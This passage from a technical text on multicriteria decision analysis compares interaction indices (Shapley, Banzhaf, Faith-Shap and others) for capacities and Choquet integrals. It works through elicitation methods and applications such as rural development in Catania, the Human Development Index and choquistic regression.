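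"Meaningless" seems too strong for cases like the dean's, where a few more answers could settle the sign. It fits binary alternatives better, because no number of strict preferences among them would settle it. Interaction compares the sizes of two increases in weight, and a ranking of groups has no information about sizes.

Labreuche suggested to Mayag and Bouyssou that analysts ask decision makers to compare the sizes of differences between options. In his experience, many are comfortable doing this for options they know well. An employer could say whether German adds more to a candidate who already speaks French or to one who does not. In a 2-additive capacity, the answer gives the sign of the index. Mayag and Bouyssou agree that such answers could drastically reduce the number of fitting capacities, but they doubt that analysts can obtain them clearly and reliably. The doubt is reasonable,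 but it applies equally to the capacity itself, whose weights are supposed to measure how much more one group of criteria is worth than another.

Another suggestion is to ask directly whether two criteria are complements or substitutes and impose the answer as a constraint. Mayag and Bouyssou are sceptical of this too. The dean might explain the two preferences by saying that mathematics and statistics are partly redundant, yet capacity 1 fits the same preferences and gives the pair a positive index. Constraining the sign would exclude capacity 1, but the remaining capacities might still not work the way the dean has in mind.

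Replacing the Shapley index with Wu and Beliakov's nonadditivity index does not solve this problem. In *On the robustness of the sign of nonadditivity index*, Kaldjob Kaldjob, Mayag and Bouyssou report that the sign of this index can also depend on which capacity the analyst chooses among those that fit the preferences.

Mayag's own alternative does not use a capacity. It ranks all combinations of marks on some criteria while the other marks stay fixed, and counts how much the ranking changes when those other marks change. For the dean, the ranking of statistics and language marks depends on the mathematics mark, because 11 and 9 rank above 13 and 7 for a strong mathematician but below them for a weak one. Statistics and language therefore get a value of 2, since the measure counts the reversal once in each direction, and the other two pairs get 0. The values for all groups are zero exactly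 when the preferences have no preferential dependence, whichever model the analyst uses. But the measure is never negative, so it cannot distinguish complements from substitutes, and it needs a full ranking of the combinations, which is much more information than the dean's two answers provide.

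## How much the choice of weights matters

Whether two criteria count as complements can depend on the interaction index, even when every weight in the capacity is known. In the four-criteria example, the Shapley interaction index is +0.133 for every pair, while the Banzhaf interaction index is −0.05. Both indices average the same four marginal interactions and differ only in how they weight the contexts.

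### One curve behind all the averages

Suppose that each criterion outside the pair is present with the same probability x, independently of the others. The pair's expected marginal interaction, which is its weighted Banzhaf interaction index with equal probabilities, is then

D(x) = Σ m(T) · x^(t−2), over all groups T that contain the pair, where t is the size of T.

D(x) is also a derivative of Owen's multilinear extension, taken at the point on the diagonal where all the probabilities equal x. It measures how much raising the probability of one criterion in the pair changes the effect of raising the other's.

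In the four-criteria example, both of the other criteria are absent with probability (1 − x)², exactly one is present with probability 2x(1 − x), and both are present with probability x². So

D(x) = 0.6(1 − x)² − 0.6 · 2x(1 − x) + 0.4x² = 0.6 − 2.4x + 2.2x².

The curve is +0.6 at x = 0 and +0.4 at x = 1. It is negative from about x = 0.39 to x = 0.70, with a minimum of −0.055 near x = 0.55.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that every cardinal-probabilistic interaction index is the average of this curve over some distribution of x, and that each index has only one such distribution. Larger groups have their own curves and distributions. The Shapley interaction index weights all values of x from 0 to 1 equally, so the index of a pair in the example is the mean height of the curve, 0.6 − 1.2 + 0.733 = +0.133. The Banzhaf interaction index fixes x at one half, which gives −0.05. The chaining index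 gives more weight to high values of x.

The proof uses the fact that these indices apply to any number of criteria and don't change when a criterion that never adds anything joins the list. The weight of m(T) in the index is the probability that the other members of T are in the context, and these probabilities must therefore be consistent across groups of every size. By a result of Felix Hausdorff, they are consistent exactly when they equal the averages of 1, x, x² and so on for some probability distribution of x between 0 and 1.

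This condition excludes some averages that would work for a fixed list of criteria. With exactly four criteria, one could average over only the contexts that contain one other criterion, which would give −0.6 in the example. But suppose we add a fifth criterion that never contributes anything. Each old context then becomes two, one with the fifth criterion and one without. The old empty context had no weight, so the new contexts of size 0 and 1 must have none. The old context with two criteria also had no weight, so the new contexts of size 2 and 3 must have none either, which leaves no contexts to average over.

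Every index covered by the theorem therefore lies between the lowest and highest points of the curve, which are −0.055 and +0.6 in the example. The two criteria are strong substitutes in half of their contexts, those with one other criterion, but no index of this kind can be more than slightly negative. The combined weight of these contexts is 2x(1 − x) at each point of the curve, which is never more than one half. The Banzhaf index is close to the minimum.

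*Faith-Shap* gives the distribution of x for two of the indices whose terms add up to the total. For pairs at order 2, the density is 2(1 − x) for the Shapley–Taylor index and 6x(1 − x) for the Faith-Shap index. The next table also includes the index that Marichal and Mathonet obtained by approximating the Choquet integral. Its last column uses order 3 for the Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap indices.

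| Index | Distribution of x for a pair | Weight of contexts with 0, 1 and 2 other criteria | Pair | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal (Möbius transform) | always 0 | 1, 0, 0 | +0.6 | −1.2 |
| External (co-Möbius transform) | always 1 | 0, 0, 1 | +0.4 | +1.0 |
| Shapley–Taylor | density 2(1 − x) | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | +0.167 | −0.65 |
| Shapley | even | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | +0.133 | −0.1 |
| Chaining | density 2x | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
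| Faith-Shap | density 6x(1 − x) | 3/10, 4/10, 3/10 | +0.06 | −0.1 |
| Choquet approximation | density 30x²(1 − x)² | 2/7, 3/7, 2/7 | +0.029 | −0.1 |
| Banzhaf | always 1/2 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | −0.05 | −0.1 |

Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, use the theorem's Shapley case to explain models built from decision trees. They compute Shapley interaction indices as a weighted average of the curve's values at a few fixed values of x. With four criteria, two values of x are enough. In the example, the curve is +0.191 when x is about 0.21 and +0.076 when x is about 0.79, so the Shapley index is their mean, +0.133. Both points lie outside the stretch where the curve is negative, while the Banzhaf index uses a point near the middle of that stretch.

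### When the indices cannot disagree

If a capacity is at most 3-additive, no group of four or more criteria contributes to the curve, which is then a straight line:

D(x) = m(ij) + x · Σ m(ijk), over all other criteria k.

The average of a straight line depends only on the mean of x. That mean is one half for the Shapley, Banzhaf and Faith-Shap indices and for the Choquet approximation, so all four give the pair the same value, m(ij) + ½ Σ m(ijk). A capacity on three criteria is at most 3-additive, so the four also agree whenever there are three criteria or fewer. The mean of x is 2/3 for the chaining index and 1/3 for the Shapley–Taylor index, so these can differ from the others even with three criteria.

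With four criteria, the curve has one more term, m(N)x², where N is the full set of criteria. For any distribution with a mean of one half, the index of a pair is then the Banzhaf index plus m(N) times the variance of x. The variance is 1/12 for the even distribution, so the Shapley index exceeds the Banzhaf index by m(N)/12. In the example, this is 2.2/12 = 0.183. The gap is the same for every pair, even when the criteria differ in importance.

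With four criteria, the Shapley index of a pair minus its Banzhaf index is m(N)/12, which is at most 0.25 in either direction. The value of m(N) is 1 minus the total weight of the triples, plus that of the pairs, minus that of the single criteria. Each triple weighs at least as much as the average of its three pairs, and each pair belongs to two triples, so the triples together weigh at least two thirds as much as the six pairs. Since no pair weighs more than 1, m(N) is at most 1 + 6/3 = 3. It is at least 1 − 4 = −3, because the pairs together weigh at least as much as the single criteria and none of the four triples weighs more than 1. If an examiner passes anyone good at two or more of four subjects, m(N) is 3, and each pair of subjects has a Shapley index of 0 and a Banzhaf index of −0.25. If the examiner requires three, m(N) is −3 and the indices are 0 and +0.25.

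For more criteria, a conversion formula by Fujimoto and colleagues gives

Shapley index of a pair = Banzhaf index of the pair + 1/12 · (the sum of the Banzhaf indices of all groups of four containing it) + 1/80 · (the same sum for groups of six) + …

Groups with an odd number of members do not contribute to the difference between the two indices, because the uniform distribution is symmetric around one half. The two indices can therefore agree on a capacity with strong interactions among five criteria, if the terms for groups of four, six and so on sum to zero.

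Every index in this class is an average of D(x), so none can be negative if D(x) is never negative, and none can be positive if D(x) is never positive. Fixing x at any value also gives an index in the class, so if D(x) is positive at one value and negative at another, the two corresponding indices have opposite signs. For a supermodular capacity, D(x) is never negative, so no index is negative.

*Faith-Shap* gives an example in which the indices disagree on the sign of an interaction. The players are the 11 members of a family that makes money from wind turbines. Each turbine brings in 3 units, and building x turbines costs x + 2 log(x + 1), so the cost per turbine falls as more people take part. However, one person alone can use a turbine the family already owns and pays nothing. The interaction index for a pair is −0.12 under Shapley, −0.29 under Shapley–Taylor, +0.07 under Faith-Shap and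 +0.09 under Banzhaf. The paper argues that the interaction should be positive because each further turbine costs less than the last.

The negative values come entirely from the context in which nobody else takes part. One person earns 3 there and two people earn only 1.8 together, so the marginal interaction is −4.2, while in every other context it is positive. The empty context has a tenth of the weight in the Shapley index but only 1/512 in the Banzhaf index. The free turbine also accounts for about a third of the Banzhaf index, because the second person forfeits the advantage and a third then looks unusually productive by comparison. The example is therefore a weak argument that the positive sign is the right one. If often no other relative takes part, a family deciding whether two members should join would want to know about the −4.2.

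### Two rules for graded marks

Perhaps we can choose the index based on the rule that turns a capacity into scores. The Choquet integral and the multilinear model both extend a capacity. When every mark is 0 or 1, both give the weight of the group of criteria marked 1, but they differ for marks in between. The Choquet integral multiplies m(T) by the lowest mark in T, and the multilinear model by the product of the marks in T. In the four-criteria example, this gives the following scores.

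| Marks | Choquet integral | Multilinear model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in all four subjects | 0.1 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 in all four subjects | 0.5 | 0.438 |
| 1, 0.8, 0 and 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The rules rank the last two students in opposite orders, although the capacity is the same.

Grabisch and colleagues derive requirements for such a rule from the way people judge options against a neutral level, 0, and a good level, 1. One requirement is that an option with the same mark α on every criterion in a group, and 0 elsewhere, should score α times the weight of the group. Otherwise comparisons between groups would depend on the arbitrary number chosen to represent "good". The multilinear model does not meet this requirement because it multiplies the term for a pair by α². Outside the range from 0 to 1, its score can fall as the marks rise. For example, if two criteria weigh 0.9 each and 1 together,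 an option with marks of 1 on both scores 1, but an option with marks of 3 on both scores 2.7 + 2.7 − 9 × 0.8 = −1.8. Grabisch and colleagues conclude that the model suits only criteria whose marks stay between 0 and 1.

The Choquet integral passes this test, but it has a problem with marks below the neutral level. With the same two criteria, a point above neutral on one adds 0.9 to the score, while a point below neutral subtracts only 0.1, the criterion's weight in the dual capacity. Of the rules Grabisch and colleagues compare, only the Šipoš integral meets all the requirements, although they note that other solutions exist. It applies the Choquet integral separately to the marks above and below neutral and subtracts the second result from the first. When no mark is below neutral, it equals the Choquet integral.

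The multilinear model is right if a mark is the probability that a student is good at a subject. A student with an independent one-in-two chance of being good at each of four subjects has a 10/16 chance of being good at two or three, which has a weight of 0.6, and a 1/16 chance of being good at all four, which has a weight of 1. The expected weight is 0.438, the same as the score in the table. If marks measure how good a student already is, the case for the Choquet integral is stronger.

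### Matching an index to a rule

When marks are independent and evenly spread, the average joint effect of raising two criteria from 0 to 1 equals their Shapley interaction index under the Choquet integral and their Banzhaf interaction index under the multilinear model.

The curve D(x) explains the pairing. The Choquet integral adds up contributions from each level u that the two marks pass. Another criterion counts as present at that level if its mark is above u, which has probability 1 − u when marks are evenly spread. The interaction at level u is therefore D(1 − u), and adding this up over all levels gives the mean of the curve, which is the Shapley index. The multilinear model multiplies marks instead. The average product of independent marks is the product of their averages, so only the average mark of one half matters, and the result is D(1/2).

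The pairing therefore depends on the marks as well as the rule. Suppose the marks in subjects 3 and 4 are evenly spread between 0.4 and 0.8. At levels below 0.4, both are present and the interaction of subjects 1 and 2 is +0.4. At levels above 0.8, neither is present and the interaction is +0.6. Between 0.4 and 0.8, the interaction averages +0.133, which is the Shapley index. Under the Choquet integral, the average joint effect is therefore 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.133 = +0.333, two and a half times the Shapley index. Under the multilinear model, it is D(0.6) = −0.048. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* proves that, for independent marks, the average joint effect under the multilinear model is always the weighted Banzhaf index, with each criterion's average mark as its probability.

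In this class, the scoring rule determines the sign of the interaction much more clearly than the difference between the Shapley and Banzhaf indices suggests. But an analyst who reports the Shapley index because the school uses the Choquet integral would still understate the effect.

The size of the improvement matters too. The Shapley index describes a jump from the worst possible mark to the best in both subjects, which few students make. Marichal and Mathonet (2009), in *Measuring the interactions among variables of functions over the unit hypercube*, define an index for any scoring rule. For a pair of subjects, it is the coefficient of the product of the two marks in the best multilinear quadratic fit to the scores. They show that one can also calculate it from smaller improvements. One draws two marks at random in each of the two subjects, raises each subject from its lower mark to its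 higher one, averages the joint effect over all draws and all values of the other marks, and divides by the average product of the two rises.

For the multilinear model, this is again the Banzhaf interaction index. For the Choquet integral, it is 1.2 times the Choquet approximation index in the table, or +0.034 in the example, and not the Shapley index. A random improvement in one subject passes a given level u with probability 2u(1 − u). The weight of level u depends on improvements in both subjects passing it, so it is proportional to u²(1 − u)² and is largest near the middle of the scale.

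The choice of weights can change the sign of the interaction index even when the rule is fixed. For example, a capacity could combine an examiner who passes anyone good at two of four subjects (90%) with one who requires all four (10%). Under the Choquet integral with evenly spread marks, any two subjects are then slight complements for jumps from 0 to 1, with a Shapley index of +0.033, but substitutes for random improvements, with an index of −0.12.

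When criteria have several levels, *An interaction index for multichoice games* calculates the average effect on a Choquet integral by adding ordinary Shapley indices, one for each grid cell between neighbouring levels. This keeps the index linked to the integral, but assumes that options are evenly spread within every cell.

### How much of the score depends on interaction

Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria*, approach the question through variance. A Sobol' index measures how much of the variance in a score comes from the joint effect of a group of marks, beyond what its smaller subgroups explain, when all marks are independent and evenly spread. For the multilinear model, they prove that the Sobol' index of a group S with s members, before division by the total variance, is

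Iᴮ(S)² / 12ˢ.

The variance therefore supports pairing the multilinear model with the Banzhaf index, although squaring the index removes its sign. In the four-criteria example, the single subjects account for 98.6% of the variance in multilinear scores, the six pairs for 0.4%, the four triples for 0.1% and the joint effect of all four subjects for 0.9%. The interaction shares are small largely because the marks are graded. If every mark is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, the divisor is 4ˢ instead of 12ˢ, and the joint effect of all four subjects accounts for 20% of the variance.

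Grabisch and Labreuche find no compact general formula for the Choquet integral and calculate the Sobol' indices only for 2-additive capacities, where the index of a pair is m(ij)²/90. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices of the pair both equal m(ij) in this case, so the result gives no reason to prefer either for the Choquet integral. In the 2-additive version of the school's capacity, the interaction of −0.4 between mathematics and physics accounts for about 6% of the variance in scores, and each interaction of +0.1 with literature accounts for less than half a percent.

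Marichal and Mathonet offer a similar check that works for any scoring rule. It measures the share of variance that the best fit of each degree explains. For the Choquet integral in the four-criteria example, a linear fit explains 90%. Adding a product term for each pair raises this by only 0.2 percentage points, so the signs of these terms have almost no effect on how well the fit predicts an average student's score. The signs may still matter for students with similar totals, who are the ones a ranking is needed to order.

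In some published work the choice of index makes no difference. *An unsupervised capacity identification approach based on Sobol' indices* uses the Banzhaf interaction index because it also uses the multilinear model. Its worked example has three criteria, with pair indices of −0.137, +0.133 and +0.133, and the Shapley interaction index would give the same values. The method itself uses 2-additive capacities, for which every index in the table gives the same value for a pair.

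### What would settle the choice

The paper on weighted Banzhaf indices states that there is "no universal power or interaction index" for every practical situation. An analyst can start by calculating D(x) for each pair. If D(x) keeps the same sign from 0 to 1, the choice of index affects only the size of the interaction, so the analyst can report its direction without defending any particular weights. If the sign changes, the analyst needs to know how often the other criteria are present.

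Records can sometimes show which weights to use. Suppose a school uses the capacity from the four-criteria example, and each student in a class is good at each subject independently and with the same probability. This probability varies between classes and averages one half. The expected interaction of two subjects is then −0.05 plus 2.2 times the variance of the probability between classes. On average, two subjects are complements if the standard deviation is more than about 0.15 and substitutes if it is less. The school can measure this standard deviation from its records. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is 0.29 and the expected interaction equals the Shapley index. If the probability is the same in every class, it is 0 and the expected interaction equals the Banzhaf index.

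Where marks are graded, the analyst also has to specify the scoring rule, the spread of the marks and the size of improvement that matters. A teacher deciding whether to offer extra lessons in two subjects cares about gains of a few marks from students' current marks. The teacher needs to know the average joint effect of those gains on the actual scores, which can be calculated directly without a standard index.

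Sometimes there is no population of options to draw on, for instance when a committee agrees on a capacity before anyone has applied. Treating the probabilities as unknown does not settle which index to use, since a single unknown probability for all criteria leads to the Shapley index and a separate unknown probability for each leads to the Banzhaf index. The choice can still be based on what the number is for. Someone who needs terms that add up to a total has to use an index built for that, and someone who expects to merge or split criteria later has a reason to use the Banzhaf index. Otherwise it is more informative to report the curve at 0, one half and 1. For a pair in the example these values are +0.6, −0.05 and +0.4, so the two criteria complement each other when an applicant has none or all of the other qualities, and hardly interact on average when each of the others is as likely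 to be present as not.

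## Drawing conclusions from elicited preferences in practice

When many capacities fit a decision maker's answers, the analyst can ask about the interaction directly, choose one fitting capacity by some rule, or keep them all and report how much the index varies.

### Asking about the interaction directly

If a decision maker says that statistics and probability overlap, the analyst can require their interaction index to be negative. This adds one linear constraint, I ≤ −δ, where δ is the smallest interaction the decision maker considers worth counting. *A review of methods for capacity identification* (Grabisch, Kojadinovic and Meyer, 2008) also allows comparisons between pairs. For example, if a decision maker says that statistics complements English more than it complements economics, the first pair's index must exceed the second's by at least δ.

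An analyst who imposes the sign of an interaction index in this way can't report it as a finding, because every capacity that meets the constraint has a negative index for statistics and probability, whatever the decision maker thinks of actual students. But the linear programme that tests for necessary interaction can show whether the decision maker's other answers already imply the sign. If they don't, the only evidence for the sign is what the decision maker said about it directly.

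### Choosing one capacity by a rule

Suppose an employer marks translators out of 10 in French and German, and prefers a specialist with 10 in either language and 0 in the other to someone with 4 in both. Each language alone must then have a weight above 0.4. The interaction index is 1 minus the sum of the two weights, so it can be anything from −1 to just under +0.2. Three common rules for selecting a value from this range give very different results.

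| Rule | What it looks for | Weight of each language | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Choquet scores closest to overall scores that the employer supplies (here 6 for each specialist) | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Largest margin | The largest possible value for the smallest lead of a preferred candidate | 1 | −1 |
| Minimum variance | Added weights as close as possible to 1/n in every context | 0.5 | 0 |

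Maximizing the margin makes the languages perfect substitutes, because perfect substitution gives the specialists the biggest lead. Minimizing the variance makes the languages independent, because moving all added weights towards 1/n also moves every interaction towards zero.

Grabisch and colleagues point out that least squares needs overall scores, which a decision maker can't always give, and that it may have many solutions. Maximizing the margin may also give several solutions, and they can be extreme. Minimizing the variance gives a single solution whenever a capacity fits the employer's answers, but the minimum-variance rule, rather than those answers, singles it out.

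The review compares the rules using the example of an institute that trains econometricians. Seven students each have a mark of either 18 or 11 in each of five subjects. The institute ranks them as follows, with each student at least half a mark ahead of the next.

| Rank | Subjects in which the student has 18 |
|---|---|
| 1 | Statistics, English |
| 2 | Statistics, economics |
| 3 | Economics, English |
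| 4 | Statistics, probability |
| 5 | Economics, management |
| 6 | Economics |
| 7 | English |

Each student's score is 11 plus 7 times the weight of the group of subjects in which the student has an 18. The ranking therefore only orders the weights of seven groups and sets a minimum gap between them, which isn't enough to determine the signs of the interaction indices. For example, one 2-additive capacity satisfies every half-mark lead and makes every pair of subjects complementary. It gives statistics alone a weight of 0.2, economics alone 0.075, and each of the other subjects alone 0. Its pair indices are 0.25 for statistics and English, 0.225 for economics and English, 0.1 for statistics and economics, 0.075 for economics and management, 0.025 for statistics and probability, and 0.01 for each of the other five pairs.

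The institute then adds that statistics and probability are equally important, as are economics and management, so the Shapley values in each pair may differ by at most 0.01. The next table shows some of the resulting indices. The minimum-distance rule selects the Choquet integral closest to the plain average of the marks.

| Pair | Largest margin | Minimum variance | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
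| Statistics and probability | −0.27 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Economics and management | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Statistics and economics | −0.17 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Statistics and English | −0.03 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Economics and English | −0.06 | +0.05 | +0.09 |

The sign of the interaction index for statistics and English, and for economics and English, depends on which rule is used. For statistics and probability, the institute's answers are enough to determine the sign, since adding up the constraints shows that the index is below −0.2 in every 2-additive capacity that fits. The student who is good at these two subjects ranks only fourth, so the pair cannot have much weight together, although each subject must be important.

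Agreement between rules is weaker evidence than such a proof. All three rules give statistics and economics a negative index, but some 3-additive capacities that meet the same conditions give them an index of +0.05.

Those capacities appear in the review's next step, where the institute imposes a sign on all ten pairs. Statistics and probability must be substitutes, as must economics and management, and all other pairs must be complements. Each index must be at least 0.05 in absolute value. No 2-additive capacity meets all these conditions. Some 3-additive capacities do, but under minimum variance nine of the ten indices are exactly +0.05 or −0.05, so both their signs and their sizes come from the institute's constraints.

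The institute could also keep a 2-additive capacity and relax the requirement that each lead be at least half a mark. The review's approximate solution preserves the ranking and all ten signs, but four of the six leads fall below half a mark.

Comparing rules takes little work because the free software *kappalab* (Grabisch, Kojadinovic and Meyer, 2023) has seven routines for choosing a capacity, including one that needs no preferences.

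### Keeping every capacity that fits

Robust ordinal regression considers every capacity that fits the elicited preferences instead of choosing one. It checks whether one option scores at least as high as another under all of these capacities or only some. The same check works for the sign of an interaction index. Positive interaction, for example, is necessary if the index is positive under all of these capacities, and only possible if it is positive under some. In the translator example, negative, zero and positive interaction are all possible, so the check does not determine the sign.

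Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) also shows how common each result is. It usually draws capacities with a hit-and-run algorithm, which starts from a capacity that satisfies the constraints, picks a random direction, moves a random distance without violating any constraint, and repeats. The analyst then calculates the ranking and the indices for each capacity in the sample.

For the translators, an even sample of the capacities that fit the employer's answers spreads both weights between 0.4 and 1. The average index is −0.4, and the index is positive in only 1 in 18 of these capacities. Without the employer's answers, it would be positive in half of all capacities. Knowing that the index is negative in 94% of the fitting capacities is much more informative than any single value in the earlier table. But this figure treats all fitting capacities as equally likely, so it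 is not the probability that the employer regards the languages as substitutes.

### Rural development in the province of Catania

*Robust sustainable development assessment with composite indices aggregating interacting dimensions* applies both methods to 51 municipalities in Sicily. It uses a 2-additive capacity on ten indicators in three groups.

| Group | Better if higher | Better if lower |
|---|---|---|
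| Economic | Share of farms run by young farmers; rural tourist beds per km² | Share of homes that residents own |
| Social | Share of people living in scattered homes, villages and small towns | Concentrated population per km²; total residents |
| Environmental | Share of Sicily's typical products; share of organic farmland | Irrigation water per hectare; livestock per hectare |

The study assumes a policymaker who makes eight statements. Five concern importance, for example that the social group matters more than the environmental group, which matters more than the economic group. The other three fix the signs of interactions, treating livestock and organic farmland as complements, tourist beds and typical products as complements, and home ownership and concentrated population as substitutes. None compares two municipalities.

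These statements leave the ranking largely undetermined. Apart from cases where one municipality is at least as good as the other on every indicator, robust ordinal regression finds only eight necessary preferences among the 1,275 pairs of municipalities. SMAA separates the municipalities more clearly, with Maniace first in 58% of the sampled capacities, Milo first in 32%, and Aci Catena last in 76%.

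In the study, the interaction indices of the three pairs of criteria with imposed signs average +0.0144, +0.0133 and −0.0163 over the sample. The averages for the other 42 pairs lie between −0.0044 and +0.0011.

According to the text, readers can deduce two interactions from these averages that the policymaker did not state. However, the first, a positive interaction between livestock and organic farmland, was one of the eight statements. The second is a negative interaction between scattered population and total residents, with an average of −0.0008.

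An average as close to zero as −0.0008 is weak evidence that the index is negative. Without any preference statements, a uniform sample of capacities would average zero for every pair, because each capacity's dual is equally likely and has the opposite index. The study also doesn't report how often each index is negative, so the average could come from capacities that nearly all give a tiny negative value, or from large positive and negative values that almost cancel.

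The study's hierarchical method can also measure interaction between groups of indicators, by adding the indices of all pairs with one indicator in each group. The reported averages give an index of −0.021 for the economic and social groups, of which −0.016 comes from the pair of home ownership and concentrated population. The index for the economic and environmental groups is +0.0125, slightly less than the +0.0133 for the pair of tourist beds and typical products alone. The imposed signs therefore largely determine these two group interactions too.

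The sampled rankings are more informative than the interactions. They show which municipalities do well under a wide range of capacities that respect the policymaker's priorities. To learn more about interaction, the analyst would have to ask the policymaker to compare some municipalities, then report how often each interaction index is positive or negative.

### How the scale affects the Human Development Index

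The Catania study converts each indicator to a scale from 0 for the worst municipality to 1 for the best. A different scale can change the results, even with the same capacity. *An outranking Choquet integral formulation for multi-criteria sorting problems with heterogeneous scales* (Pelissari and Duarte, 2019) compares three cars on speed and fuel consumption, which are equally important and have an interaction index of +0.2.

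| Car | Top speed | Distance per litre | Score with ratings from 1 to 3 | Score on a worst-to-best scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 km/h | 10 km | 2.4 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 202 km/h | 12 km | 2.4 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 200 km/h | 12 km | 1.8 | 0.40 |

Car 1 ties for first place on one scale and for last place on the other. The interactions that an analyst infers from a ranking also depend on the scale.

The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index, for example, combines ratings of each country's health, education and income, each between 0 and 1. The index was originally the plain average of these ratings, but since 2010 it has been their geometric mean, the cube root of their product.

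Mayag's *A robust interpretation of criteria interactions* (2024) examined what this ranking implies about interaction. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so averaging the logarithms of the three ratings ranks countries in the same order. This average is an additive model with no interaction, so neither positive nor negative interaction is necessary.

Zero interaction isn't necessary either, as with any strict preferences. Mayag gives health and education an interaction index of +0.000015, and the order of the top ten and bottom ten countries in the 2021 ranking stays the same. The value is tiny because the two closest neighbours in the ranking differ by only 0.000094 on the logarithmic scale. The example gives no reason to think that health and education interact to any meaningful degree.

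The conclusion that no interaction is necessary also depends on taking logarithms. A country with 0.8 in all three dimensions has an index of 0.8, while one with 0.6, 0.8 and 1 in any order has an index of 0.783. If a 2-additive Choquet integral of the original ratings ranks the balanced country above all six of these unbalanced profiles, its three pair indices must have a positive sum, so at least one pair is complementary. On the logarithmic scale, a gain from a low rating counts for more than an equal gain from a high one, so the scale rewards balance without any interaction.

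### Interaction that changes with the level of the scores

Sometimes no single capacity fits because interaction differs between weak and strong options. *As simple as possible but not simpler in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco, 2019) describes a dean who marks mathematics and physics out of 30 and ranks six students.

| Rank | Student | Mathematics | Physics |
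|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 28 | 28 |
| 2 | C | 26 | 30 |
| 3 | B | 30 | 26 |
| 4 | E | 25 | 21 |
| 5 | F | 21 | 25 |
| 6 | D | 23 | 23 |

Among the strong students, the dean prefers the balanced one, A. C's Choquet score is 26 plus 4 times the weight of physics, and A's is 28, so physics alone must weigh less than 0.5. Mathematics alone weighs even less, because B ranks below C. The two subjects together weigh 1, which is more than the sum of their separate weights, so they are complements. Among the weak students, the dean prefers someone with one relatively good mark. F's score is 21 plus 4 times the weight of physics, which is higher than D's 23, so physics alone must weigh more than 0.5. Mathematics alone weighs even more, because E ranks above F. The separate weights therefore add up to more than 1, and the two subjects are substitutes.

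A level-dependent capacity resolves the conflict by using one capacity for marks up to 25 and another for marks above 25. The analyst splits each mark at 25, calculates a Choquet integral for each part with its own capacity, and adds the two results. With the boundary set at 25, the dean's ranking determines the sign of the interaction in both bands, even though the dean says nothing directly about interaction.

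The overall index is the average of the two bands' indices, weighted by width, so it can hide the change between them. On a scale from 18 to 30, an index of −0.25 from 18 to 25 and +0.35 from 25 to 30 gives an overall index of (7 × −0.25 + 5 × 0.35)/12 = 0. Reporting the bands separately is therefore better.

Interaction can also change in the other direction. In the paper's application to universities, graduation rate and on-time graduation are complements at low scores and substitutes at high ones, for both bachelor's and master's programmes. The rationale is that a modest university deserves a bonus if its students both graduate and do so on time, while good universities attract good students, who can be expected to do both. The decision maker states these signs directly and the analysis imposes them, so the change of sign is an assumption, unlike in the dean's case.

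The boundary between bands is another assumption. Arcidiacono and colleagues advise analysts to agree on it with the decision maker, because a boundary that makes the model fit may mean nothing to that person. They also offer a version in which the capacity changes gradually. In the dean's case, the interaction then passes through zero at 25.

The two versions give the same signs but can differ considerably on how often one student beats another. For example, one new student scores 26 in mathematics and 29 in physics, and another scores 30 and 27. The first student beats the second for 11% of the fitting capacities if the capacity jumps at 25, but for only 0.3% if it changes gradually.

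## Reading capacities learned from data

Often there is no decision maker to question, only a record of outcomes, such as which patients turned out to have a disease. A computer can fit a capacity to such examples, and the capacity's interaction indices describe the fitted model. Whether they also describe the patients depends on which combinations of inputs occur in the data and on how the fitting method chooses among models that fit about equally well.

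### From logistic regression to a learned capacity

Logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. Fallah Tehrani, Cheng and Hüllermeier (2011), in *Choquistic Regression*, replaced the weighted sum with a Choquet integral. Fallah Tehrani, Cheng and colleagues (2012), in *Learning monotone nonlinear models using the Choquet integral*, give the full method. The probability of a "yes" for inputs x is

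P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(C(x) − β))),

where C(x) is the Choquet score, β is the score at which yes and no are equally likely, and γ sets how steeply the probability rises around β. With β = 0.7 and γ = 10, a score of 0.8 gives a probability of 0.73.

Each input first needs a scale from 0 to 1 on which higher is better. The 2012 paper replaces each value with the share of training examples that have the same or a lower value. A program then searches for the γ, β and Möbius transform m that make the recorded outcomes most probable, while keeping the capacity monotone. It also subtracts a penalty proportional to the sum of all |m(T)|, which pushes many of the m(T) to zero.

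The next table gives the average error on held-out examples for four of the paper's nine data sets, after training on 80% of the examples. The last column uses the k chosen by cross-validation, which tests each k on parts of the training data set aside for this purpose.

| Data set | Examples | Inputs | Logistic regression | Unrestricted capacity | k-additive capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices in Den Bosch | 120 | 8 | 16.2% | 21.9% | 14.2% |
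| Recurrence of breast cancer | 286 | 7 | 27.7% | 28.5% | 25.0% |
| Acceptance of job applicants | 1,000 | 4 | 28.4% | 29.0% | 28.1% |
| Acceptability of cars | 1,728 | 6 | 13.3% | 2.7% | 2.7% |

On the first three data sets, the unrestricted capacity does worse than a weighted sum because it is flexible enough to fit noise in the training examples. For the job applicants, even the best k improves on the weighted sum by only 0.3 percentage points. That is far less than the variation between random splits of the data, so there is little reason to interpret the interactions in that model.

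The car ratings, by contrast, come from explicit rules that first combine buying price with maintenance cost, and separately combine doors, passenger capacity and boot size into comfort. Fallah Tehrani and colleagues found that the learned interactions tend to be smaller within these groups than between them, so the indices partly recover the rules. But this is close to an ideal test because, unlike medical records, the 1,728 cars cover every possible combination of the six inputs' levels once, so no two inputs are correlated.

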